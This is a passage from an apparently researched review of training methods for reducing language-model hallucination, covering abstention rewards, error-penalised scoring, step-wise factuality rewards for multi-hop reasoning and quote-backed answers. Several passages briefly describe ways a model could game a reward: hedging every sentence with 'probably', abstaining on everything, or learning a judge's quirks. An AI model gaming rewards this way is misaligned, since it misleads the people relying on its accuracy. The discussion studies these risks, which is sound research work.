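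Models are also likely to say "I don't know" more often to questions about little-known places or people, because they have the least information on those subjects. People who ask such questions were getting the most false answers before, so abstention would spare them more false answers than other users, but it would also leave more of their questions unanswered.

Some of this loss is recoverable. When the prompt required a best guess, the trained model answered 20.6% of PopQA questions and 48.8% of GPQA questions correctly, slightly more than the original model on both. Training had changed when the model answered without removing its knowledge. An assistant that says it is unsure and offers a clearly labeled guess on request could give both groups most of what they need.

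### Why most tests reward a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing after training partly because developers choose between them using tests that reward guessing. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing never has a lower expected score than abstaining.

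A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, the expected score for answering is

$$p - L(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. If an error costs 3 points, the threshold is 3/4. A model that is 80% sure would gain 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure would lose 0.2. Working backwards, a tester who wants models to answer only above a confidence of $t$ should set the penalty at $t/(1-t)$. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2.)

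For example, under ordinary scoring, Qwen3-8B scored lower on both PopQA and GPQA after Binary RAR training because it gave fewer correct answers. The trained model would score higher than the original if each wrong answer lost more than about 0.05 points on PopQA and more than about 0.21 on GPQA.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its scoring guide an abstention may still score below a reasonable answer that contains a hallucination. The peer-reviewed version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and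 was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made many fewer errors.

Their remedy is to put the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is free and hold back when errors are expensive. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. With ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced both wrong and correct answers, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty they tried. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

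### Objections to the incentive argument

Another result from Kalai and colleagues suggests that incentives are only part of the problem. They told the four models the exact penalty for an error, and the models abstained more as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. Either the models overestimated how likely their answers were to be correct, or earlier training had made them guess despite the stated penalty.

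The argument also doesn't measure how much damage current tests have done. It proves which strategy maximizes a model's score, but developers can have other goals, and the experiment with the four models changed their instructions, not their training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. That is true in principle, but the number of correct answers a model would have to withhold depends on how well it can distinguish them from incorrect ones.

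Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the cause inside ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured whether each model leaned toward answering or abstaining before it wrote its first word. The models leaned toward answering 27% of unanswerable questions, although their internal activity carried information about which questions were unanswerable. The parts of the network that push toward answering tended to act before the parts that push toward abstaining, which were often too weak. A small classifier trained on the activity of these parts made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did.

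The models' information about which questions were answerable was incomplete, so Nguyen and colleagues go a little too far in calling this a failure of control rather than knowledge. The models' leaning would correctly rank an answerable question against an unanswerable one about 81% of the time, so some wrong answers may come from mistakes about what can be answered. Their finding is also compatible with the incentive argument, because training that rewards guessing could have produced this imbalance.

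### Training with a reward for abstaining

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, giving a point for a correct final answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. This is reinforcement learning without preferences, but it creates the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 8% of one set of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%. None of the four trained models abstained on more than 16% of the questions in any of three unanswerable sets. Shi and colleagues call this decline in abstention the "hallucination tax".

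In one example, somebody erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the problem gives the average of the rest but not the list's first number. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a point for answering "I don't know" to them. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems. It stayed at 72% on another test. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training data.

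The same model also abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the skill carries over from mathematics, but the only answerable questions they tested were mathematical. A model that declined most factual questions, answerable or not, could also score 99%, so judging whether the skill carried over requires knowing how many answerable factual questions the model refused.

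Their reward teaches the model to recognize defective questions, but not to admit ignorance more generally. When a problem has a solution, "I don't know" still gets no reward, so a model that finds the problem too hard does better to guess.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, rewarded abstention on ordinary questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer −1, and "I don't know" a value $r$ that they varied. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability $p$ of being correct is above $(1+r)/2$. They trained Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with four options plus "I don't know".

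| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence above which answering pays | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8% / 48.6% / 6.6% | 65.4% / 27.3% / 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0.0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0.0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
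| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0% / 0.0% / 100.0% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

When the reward for abstaining, $r$, was −0.5, a blind guess among four options earned as much on average as abstaining, and neither model ever abstained. When $r$ was 0.3, Granite abstained on every question. A model that could recognize its best answers would still have given those it was more than 65% confident in, so Granite either couldn't recognize them or had learned to abstain regardless of confidence. Training can get stuck in this state because GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same question, and there are none when every answer is "I don't know".

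Jha and colleagues rightly describe Qwen's result with $r$ at 0.3 as a marked reduction in hallucination. Compared with the model before training, wrong answers fell by 17.0 points, but correct answers fell by 17.4. Qwen lost about one correct answer for each error it avoided, while Binary RAR lost one for every 18 on PopQA. With $r$ at 0, Qwen lost almost ten points of correct answers and made about as many errors as before training. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's collapse is too large to be chance.

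On mathematics problems without answer options, the reward alone did not teach Granite to abstain, because the model had said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training and so there were almost no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues got it to abstain by first training it to imitate "I don't know" on a random 30% of questions. It then gave 35% correct and 26% wrong answers, compared with 66% correct and 34% wrong for the model trained without this step. The extra step therefore reduced wrong answers by 8 percentage points and correct answers by 31. Training a model to abstain on random questions seems to teach it to say "I don't know" without teaching it when to do so, much as Kang and colleagues found with trivia questions.

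### Admitting doubt about part of an answer

These experiments mostly treat abstention as a choice about the whole answer, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does too. It counts a biography with one falsehood as an error, just like a biography with ten, which is clearly worse.

The penalty rule works better when it applies to each claim separately. Suppose a model writing a biography assigns a probability of 98% to its answer for the person's profession, 80% to the birthplace and 40% to the year of birth. Refusing the request would withhold two facts that are probably true, and answering in full would include a probable error. If a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses 3, stating a claim with probability $p$ adds $4p - 3$ points on average. Stating the profession adds 0.92 points and the birthplace adds 0.20, but the year subtracts 1.40, so the best answer leaves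 out the year.

Under this rule, the decision about the year doesn't depend on the rest of the answer. With precision as the reward, the same claim could raise the score of a poor answer and lower that of a good one. With Binary RAR, one mistake cancels the reward for everything else. The reward that Kang and colleagues used for long answers already scores each claim separately.

A model with low confidence in an exact year can often give a less specific answer. "Born in the 1950s" might be 90% likely to be correct and would be worth including. Kalai and colleagues recommend giving the most useful answer that meets the required level of confidence. Their example is answering "sometime in autumn" when asked for a date.

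If the user asked for the year, the answer should also say that the model doesn't know it. Silently leaving it out could suggest that the model overlooked the question, or that the year doesn't matter. If nobody asked, leaving it out is usually fine, since a list of everything the model doesn't know would bury the useful part. Likewise, if a user asks what the symptoms of a stroke are, who is at risk and what a bystander should do, and the model is unsure only about the last part, it should answer the first two and say plainly that it can't answer the third.

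Most factuality rewards don't train models to admit uncertainty about particular facts. VeriScore counts verifiable claims about the world, so "I'm not sure of the year" earns no more than leaving the year out. Binary RAR doesn't penalize the admission, but it gives no extra reward for it. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that their models began to admit uncertainty about particular facts in long answers, but their detailed analysis of abstention covers only short questions.

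A reward for long answers could give a small credit for admitting that the answer lacks something the user asked for, and subtract points for omitting it without comment. The credit would have to be smaller than the reward for a correct claim, or a model could score well by admitting ignorance of everything. Hedged claims also need checking, because a model could avoid penalties by adding "probably" to every sentence. If claims marked "probably" are true as often as unmarked ones, the word doesn't help readers judge which claims are less reliable.

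## Whether the gains reach questions that need several steps of reasoning

Small models can get better at multi-step questions with further training, but little of the evidence comes from training on preferences. In one 2026 experiment, DPO raised the share of exactly correct answers to multi-hop questions by nearly five percentage points over supervised fine-tuning. A language model chose the preferred answers with help from fact checks, so the result is weak evidence about general preferences. Most other studies of multi-step questions base the reward on whether the final answer is correct, on a check of each step, or on both.

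### What a verdict on the whole answer can't locate

Suppose a user asks in which country the author of *Frankenstein* was born. A model has to find the author and then her birthplace. Here are four answers it might give:

| Reasoning | Final answer | True steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley wrote it, and she was born in London | England (right) | 2 of 2 |
| Jane Austen wrote it, and she was born in Hampshire | England (right) | 1 of 2 |
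| Bram Stoker wrote it, and he was born in Dublin | Ireland (wrong) | 1 of 2 |
| Mary Shelley wrote it, and she was born in Edinburgh | Scotland (wrong) | 1 of 2 |

The Stoker answer is fluent and its conclusion follows from its premises. Stoker was born in Dublin, so the only false step is the claim that he wrote *Frankenstein*. The Austen answer contains the same kind of mistake but still gives the right country, because Austen and Shelley were both born in England.

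If a judge prefers the correct answer to the Stoker answer, the label doesn't identify the authorship claim as the error. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and DPO gives every token in the losing answer the same downward weight. It therefore discourages the true statement about Stoker's birthplace along with the false one about the book. A large collection of pairs may correct this, since true statements should appear more often in winning answers. But a judge who checks only the country has no factual reason to choose between the Shelley and Austen answers, and may pick whichever reads better.

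Factual precision doesn't solve the problem either, because all three flawed answers score 50%, even though one reaches the right conclusion and the other two go wrong at different steps.

Each additional reasoning step is another chance to make a mistake. If each of four steps is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right only about 66% of the time ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$). Getting all four right 90% of the time would require about 97% accuracy at each step.

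Correct final answers can hide many of these mistakes. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, and a chain with a false step still gives the right one half the time. The model would then answer about 83% of questions correctly, and about one in five of those correct answers would come from reasoning with a false step. This calculation is only a guide to how far answer accuracy and sound reasoning can differ, because real steps aren't independent. An early mistake can spoil everything after it, while a model that rereads its work may catch the mistake.

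### Rewards for the right final answer

The models best known for multi-step reasoning learned mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rather than from preferences between answers. In this method, a program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs its code, and gives a point if it is correct. This avoids the problem of raters who favor confident wording, but the Shelley and Austen answers would earn the same point.

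Chen and colleagues used VeriScore to compare two reasoning models with similar models that hadn't had this training, on six sets of requests for long answers. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the reasoning model's answer to its counterpart's.

| Average over six sets | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
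| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |

The share of unsupported claims was 13 points higher for QwQ-32B and 10 points higher for DeepSeek-R1, and both did worse on all six sets. QwQ-32B gave more supported detail, while R1 gave less. GPT-4o still preferred the reasoning models' answers overall, so preferences from a similar judge would have favored the less factual model in each pair.

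Chen and colleagues suspect that training aimed at mathematics and programming neglected other facts, but they didn't test this. The paired models may also differ in other parts of their training. Chen and colleagues' own model also reasons before answering, and its precision rose when the reward included a fact check, so reasoning first doesn't seem to be the problem in itself. That model's reasoning mostly used synthesis, summary and comparison, whereas the reasoning in an existing collection relied more on calculation, exploration and backtracking.

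Both reasoning models date from early 2025, and the July 2026 edition of the paper adds no newer ones, so it provides no evidence on whether the gap persists in models released in 2026.

Even among older models, reasoning models didn't always do worse. Li and Ng (2025) tested models on three sets of short questions in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, published at the NeurIPS conference as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, against 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and also did worse on the other two sets. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4o on all three, with 62.4% against 59.0% on TruthfulQA.

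The largest losses in Li and Ng's study are also poor evidence about reinforcement learning. Four of the six groups they compared use "distilled" reasoning models, which learned by imitating R1's written reasoning. One of these, with 7 billion parameters, scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where the model only has to say which of two answers is correct and guessing would give about 50%. A score that low suggests that the model often failed to give a usable response or had a strong bias toward the wrong option, neither of which would show that it lacked the facts.

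### Why one reward per answer gives little guidance

Li and Ng offer a mathematical explanation for hallucination in reasoning models. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, scoring 1 if correct and 0 if not. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a correct answer produces an update $v$ that makes that answer more likely, and a wrong answer produces no update. The average update is $pv$, and its variance is $p(1-p)\lVert v\rVert^2$, where $\lVert v\rVert$ is the size of $v$.

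They describe this variance as extremely high when $p$ is small. Strictly, $p(1-p)$ shrinks toward zero as $p$ does, and the variance is high only in relation to the average update:

$$\frac{p(1-p)\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert pv\rVert^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If a question takes four steps, each right 90% of the time, and only a sound chain of steps gives the right answer, $p$ is 0.66 and this ratio is about 0.5. If each step is right only half the time, $p$ falls to 0.06 and the ratio rises to 15. Most attempts then teach the model nothing, and an occasional one produces a large update. Even with eight attempts at such a question, there is about a 60% chance that all of them fail and the model learns nothing from it.

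A model that rarely finds the right answer has to keep trying varied answers, and Li and Ng argue that this randomness increases the risk of hallucination. If a model instead gets stuck on one wrong answer, it is never rewarded, so no update moves it toward the right one.

These arguments explain why training on hard questions can be slow or unstable, but not why it would make a model less truthful, since noisy updates don't tend to favor false statements. The calculation also doesn't describe GRPO, the method used in the experiments, which discourages a wrong answer whenever another sampled answer to the same question is right.

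### Checking every sentence of the reasoning

Li and Ng's remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), gives the model feedback on each sentence. A small checking model compares the sentence with Wikipedia passages supplied for the question. The sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. With $f_j$ for the score of sentence $j$ and $N$ for the number of sentences, the reward is

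$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

In the *Frankenstein* example, suppose each step is one sentence and the passages cover only the novel and Mary Shelley. The correct answer earns 2 points. The Austen answer earns 1 for its conclusion and loses half a point for the false authorship, since the passages don't mention where Austen was born. The Stoker answer earns −0.5, and the Edinburgh answer earns 0 because its true and false steps cancel out. The average is 0.5, so training encourages the correct answer, neither encourages nor discourages the Austen answer, and discourages the other two. A reward based only on the final answer would have encouraged the Austen answer as much as the correct one.

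FSPO then adjusts training for individual sentences within each answer. It encourages supported sentences even in below-average answers and discourages contradicted sentences even in above-average ones. Training on the Edinburgh answer would therefore still reinforce the statement that Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*.

Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 multi-hop questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the share of truthful or correct answers. HalluQA is a Chinese test of hallucination, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems.

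| Before → after FSPO | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% | 39.5% → 52.0% | 35.7% → 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% → 54.0% | 38.4% → 64.7% | 32.0% → 50.0% | 51.6% → 74.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% | 12.2% → 42.0% | 33.1% → 68.3% |

These gains come from both the step checks and the reward for correct answers. In a separate comparison using Qwen2.5-7B-Base, FSPO did better on HaluEval and MATH-500 than GRPO with only the answer reward. It also did better than a version that added the factuality scores to the total reward without adjusting individual sentences. The FSPO model's reasoning scored higher for factuality than the answer-only model's and was about as long, so writing less doesn't explain the gain.

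However, none of the hallucination tests scores the model's own multi-step answers. TruthfulQA and HalluQA consist of short questions, and in HaluEval the model chooses from supplied answers. The multi-hop questions were used only for training, so other researchers had to test whether FSPO improves answers to them.

### A cheaper signal from Wikipedia

Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Beyond Math and Code* while developing CorVer, a faster alternative to checking every sentence with a language model. Such checking is slow because training generates so many sentences. They calculate that 100 updates, with three questions each, 16 answers per question and five sentences per answer, would require 24,000 checks.

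CorVer replaces these checks with a count. A small model picks out the subject and object of each sentence, and CorVer uses an index to find how often their words appear near each other in Wikipedia. A sentence loses 0.2 points for no co-occurrences, loses 0.1 for one to four, neither loses nor gains points for five to 19, and gains 0.1 for 20 or more. The model being trained also gets rewards for a correct final answer and for following the required format. It has no access to Wikipedia when it answers.

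Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand to see whether such counts indicate that a sentence is correct. Only 24% of the sentences with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20. CorVer therefore penalizes some rarely mentioned facts and rewards some false statements about familiar names.

It also ignores how the names are related. Bram Stoker and *Frankenstein* probably appear together often in articles about horror fiction, so the sentence claiming that he wrote it could earn a bonus, though the wrong final answer would still count against the model. If Jane Austen's name also appeared near the title often enough, the Austen answer would earn both the bonus and the reward for a correct conclusion.

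Fan and colleagues trained four models separately on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of multi-hop questions, and tested them without supporting documents. The figures are the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Untrained → FSPO → CorVer | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.0% → 14.8% → 16.4% | 3.0% → 18.7% → 19.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.9% → 17.2% → 17.9% | 12.5% → 16.9% → 25.3% |
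| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.4% → 18.9% → 22.8% | 8.9% → 24.3% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.0% → 21.1% → 21.4% | 21.6% → 19.5% → 27.5% |

"Untrained" here means before this extra training. CorVer improved every model on both sets, and FSPO did so in seven of the eight cases. The exception was Qwen3-8B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which did slightly worse after FSPO, so checking each sentence doesn't guarantee better answers. But a competitor ran FSPO for this comparison, and FSPO's own developers might have got better results.

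The table has no run with only the answer reward, so it can't show how much the sentence rewards contributed. Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to give short answers in the form the test requires, especially for Llama-3.2-3B, which started at 3%.

The same Llama model provides a better comparison on five sets of mostly single-fact questions. Its average accuracy was 30.3% before training, 32.6% with rewards for correct answers and format, and 37.7% when CorVer's sentence rewards were added. Averaging the sentence rewards over the whole response lowered accuracy to 35.5%, which suggests that locating the doubtful sentences helps, as it did in the RLFH experiment. The 32.6% result is also relevant to the dispute about reasoning models, because it shows that rewarding correct final answers didn't reduce factual accuracy when the training questions were about facts.

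The reasoning improved much less than the answers. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, FActScore rated 85.0% of the claims in the trained Llama model's reasoning as supported, up from 83.7%. About a third of the model's responses contained no claim that the checker could score. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't explicitly check the links between reasoning steps.

CorVer's main practical advantage is speed. On two Qwen3 models, training took an average of 1 hour 49 minutes, compared with about 10 hours for FSPO.

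### Preference pairs that take the reasoning into account

*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) keeps preference tuning but adds information about how each answer reaches its conclusion. It turns an answer into a small graph, usually of three to six claims, with arrows showing which claims support which. The Stoker answer would have one claim about authorship and one about birthplace, both leading to "Ireland".

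A structure score rewards claims that lie on a path from the premises to the conclusion. It subtracts points for circular arguments, unsupported claims and contradictions. A second score covers factual accuracy and success at the task. The program also extracts each graph three times and gives a pair less weight if the results disagree or the claims are hard to verify. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,w \log \sigma\big(\beta m + \gamma\,\Delta r\big)$$

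where $m$ is the usual DPO margin between winner and loser, $\Delta r$ is the winner's combined score minus the loser's, $w$ is the weight of the pair, and $\gamma$ sets the influence of the scores.

As printed, the added term seems to work against its purpose. Its value stays fixed as the model learns, and a well-reasoned winner increases the total, so the pair counts as already partly learned. With $\gamma$ at 1, $w$ at 1 and $m$ at 0, a pair has a pull of 0.27 if the winner's score is one point higher and 0.73 if it is one point lower. F-DPO subtracts its factuality term, which has the opposite effect. Abas and colleagues nevertheless report that accuracy on school mathematics fell from 62.8% to 58.9% when they set $\gamma$ to 0. The formula may contain a sign error, or the term may help for a reason they don't explain.

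The models were tested on multi-hop questions from HotpotQA-Long and MuSiQue-Long. "Long" refers to the supporting texts, which average 2,100 tokens in HotpotQA-Long and 3,200 in MuSiQue-Long. Path coverage measures how much of the graph connects the premises to the conclusion.

| | HotpotQA-Long: exact match | HotpotQA-Long: path coverage | MuSiQue-Long: exact match | MuSiQue-Long: path coverage |
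|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.7% | 52.3% | 28.9% | 48.7% |
| DPO | 39.5% | 58.6% | 33.6% | 54.2% |
| TUR-DPO | 43.3% | 66.1% | 37.7% | 61.8% |

Ordinary DPO raised accuracy over the SFT model by 4.8 points on one set and 4.7 on the other, and TUR-DPO scored another 3.8 and 4.1 points higher. Because both methods started from the same SFT model, these gains are direct evidence that preference tuning can improve answers to multi-hop questions.

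The experiment didn't train a model on human labels alone, so it isn't evidence that people's general preferences have this effect. About 354,000 of the 614,000 training pairs came from mathematics, reasoning and factual questions. For those, a language model judge ranked four answers, with automatic checks of arithmetic, contradictions and facts in Wikipedia. The other pairs used human labels for summaries and assistant conversations.

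TUR-DPO's advantage over DPO grew with the length of the answer. On factual questions, its accuracy was 1.1% higher than DPO's in relative terms for the shortest quarter of answers and 6.4% higher for the longest quarter. This is consistent with the idea that checking the structure helps more when there are more steps, although the answers averaged only 32 tokens. Abas and colleagues tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and leave larger ones to future work.

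### Whether faithful reasoning costs accuracy

Training a model to justify its answers from supplied documents could make those answers less accurate. The added goal may conflict with getting the answer right, and it discourages the model from using true facts that the documents omit. Rewarding faithful reasoning would also discourage shortcuts that can lead to the right answer, such as guessing from a name in the question.

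Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, tested a method called CRAFT on questions that need several steps of reasoning. The model receives a question and a set of documents, only some of which are relevant. It writes a plan, lists the documents it will use, reasons from them with citations and gives an answer. Training uses GRPO and rewards the model for following the format, citing the right documents and giving an exactly correct answer.

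A language model judge supplies another reward based on whether the reasoning follows the plan, uses only the listed documents, supports the answer and makes claims that the cited documents back up. The judge would fail the Austen answer if the documents named Mary Shelley as the author, even though the final answer is correct.

| Qwen2.5-7B: exact match / judged faithful | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
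|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.8% / 58.5% | 56.5% / 83.3% | 57.9% / 76.9% |
| SFT | 31.0% / 51.2% | 57.8% / 83.4% | 62.7% / 79.0% |
| GRPO without the judge's reward | 51.5% / 82.0% | 62.5% / 94.8% | 76.5% / 94.7% |
| GRPO with the judge's reward | 53.1% / 83.9% | 64.1% / 96.3% | 78.2% / 96.8% |

Adding the judge's reward improved both accuracy and faithfulness on all three sets. When Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three simpler formats, accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.0 points in all 12 cases.

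However, the test was mild. The judge's reward raised faithfulness by only about two points, because the other rewards had already produced most of the improvement. One of those rewarded citing the right documents, so even the run without the judge included some training in faithfulness. A much stronger emphasis on faithful reasoning might still reduce accuracy.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was less reliable than reinforcement learning. Across the four formats and three datasets, it lowered accuracy in 5 of 12 cases and faithfulness in 8. Model size also mattered. The model with 0.5 billion parameters got almost no answers right in the full format, and its accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 6.0% to 1.4%. Producing a plan, citations and reasoning seems to have been too much for a model that small.

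The 7B model did better when it wrote out its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained it to give only an answer, it scored 60.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 18 points below the version that used the full format. The difference was 3 points on MuSiQue and 4 on HotpotQA.

Faithful reasoning still did not always lead to a correct answer. On MuSiQue, the fully trained model passed the faithfulness check 83.9% of the time but matched the reference answer only 53.1% of the time, so at least 30% of its responses passed the check without an exact match. Some of these may have been correct answers in different words, but in others the model probably reasoned consistently from the wrong document or stopped one step too early.

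The same judge model supplied the reward and measured the result, so the trained model might have learned the judge's quirks. To check the judge, two people applied the same four tests to 500 of the trained model's MuSiQue responses, and they agreed with the judge 93% of the time on average. This makes the final scores more credible, but it doesn't confirm the size of the improvement, because the check didn't include responses from before training.

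### Coherence and questions with several parts

Liu and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence on coherence, because one of their tests is whether the reasoning supports the answer. Human annotators passed 84% of the 500 responses on this test and agreed with the language-model judge on 96%, more than on any other test. A language model may therefore be a usable judge of coherence when the reasoning is short and explicit.

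The graphs built by Abas and colleagues show a similar improvement from preference tuning. Path coverage rose by about six points from SFT to ordinary DPO, whose loss includes no structure score. The further rise with TUR-DPO is less informative because that model was trained on the same kind of score used to measure the result.

Their error analysis suggests that TUR-DPO helps most with the links between claims, though much of the apparent gain comes from a rise in formatting errors. Per 100 errors, logical leaps fell from 28 after DPO to 19 after TUR-DPO and contradictions from 10 to 7, drops of about 30%, while hallucinated entities fell by 19% and arithmetic mistakes by 13%. But formatting errors rose from 23 to 41, which lowers the shares of the other types. With formatting errors excluded, logical leaps made up 36% of errors after both SFT and DPO, and 32% after TUR-DPO.

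Coherence and accuracy do not always improve together. Wen and colleagues' model produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers, and the FactTune biographies became more accurate but lost their chronological order. FSPO and CorVer score sentences separately, so neither would detect a false "because" between two true statements unless it also led to a wrong final answer.

There is much less evidence on questions with several parts. Questions in HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA require several facts but have one short answer, so they don't test whether a model covers everything the user asked. In the closest test, people examined 150 answers from each of the two long sets used by Abas and colleagues. TUR-DPO's answers included all the necessary supporting facts 72.3% of the time, compared with 61.7% for DPO. There is no figure for SFT, so we can't tell whether ordinary DPO made the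 answers more or less complete.

CRAFT's plan divides the question into smaller ones, and the judge checks that the reasoning addresses them. Because the check compares the reasoning with the model's own plan, it can miss anything the plan leaves out. For the earlier question about strokes, a plan could leave out what a bystander should do. An answer that followed that plan would pass the check but omit the most urgent information in an emergency.

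## Whether preference tuning keeps answers faithful to supplied documents

Preference tuning can make answers more faithful to supplied documents, as long as the person or model choosing the preferred answers checks them against those documents. In one experiment, people compared answers with the source passages at hand, and training on their choices reduced factual errors without a separate fact check. In another, training on general preferences about summaries lowered the main consistency score of all three models tested. One small model trained with strict checking made far fewer unsupported claims, but also about half as many supported ones.

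Raters can catch errors more easily when they have the source document. To check a biography written from memory, a rater has to find evidence, but with the source on the screen she only has to find the right sentence. She is then checking only whether the answer matches the source, not whether it is true. An answer can be faithful to a source that is wrong, as in the earlier example of the article that misprinted the year of the Ebola vaccine, or it can be true but missing from the source.

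### Two early systems that quoted their sources

OpenAI's WebGPT answered questions using a simple text browser, where it could search Bing, follow links and save quotations. It then wrote a paragraph from the question and the saved quotations. To build it, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) first trained GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 sessions of people using the same browser. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, nearly all to questions from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

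Raters saw each answer with its quotations. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well the evidence supported each claim, and then chose the more useful answer, giving the most weight to unsupported claims. They didn't have to do their own research, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective. For most of the project, the detailed steps were optional 90% of the time, and training used only the final choice. Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's labelers did, although the tasks were different.

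DeepMind's GopherCite followed a few months later with a stricter format. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, to give an answer followed by one quotation from a web page. The software allowed only word-for-word quotations. Raters checked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, then chose the better of two answers.

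GopherCite's reward model was trained on about 33,000 of these pairs. Like the raters, it saw the quotation but not the rest of the page, so neither could tell whether the surrounding text changed the quotation's meaning. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the reward model that never saw the passage had no evidence.

### Training compared with picking the best of 64

Both teams used their reward models for reinforcement learning and for best-of-64 sampling, in which the language model generated 64 answers and the system showed the one with the highest reward model score. Both methods rely on people's preferences, but only reinforcement learning is preference tuning, because best-of-64 sampling leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

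| GopherCite: answers that raters found plausible and supported | Short factual questions | ELI5 questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| SFT, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of several | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

Reinforcement learning added about ten points on both kinds of question. Picking the best of 64 answers added 30 points on short questions and 22 on ELI5. Using both gave the best result on ELI5 but not on short questions, perhaps because reinforcement learning made the answers more alike and left less to choose from. Each figure comes from only 115 or 121 questions and could be off by six to eight points, so the gap between 80.0% and 74.8% may be due to chance. The SFT model had already benefited from human judgment, since it was trained only on answers that raters had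 found plausible and supported.

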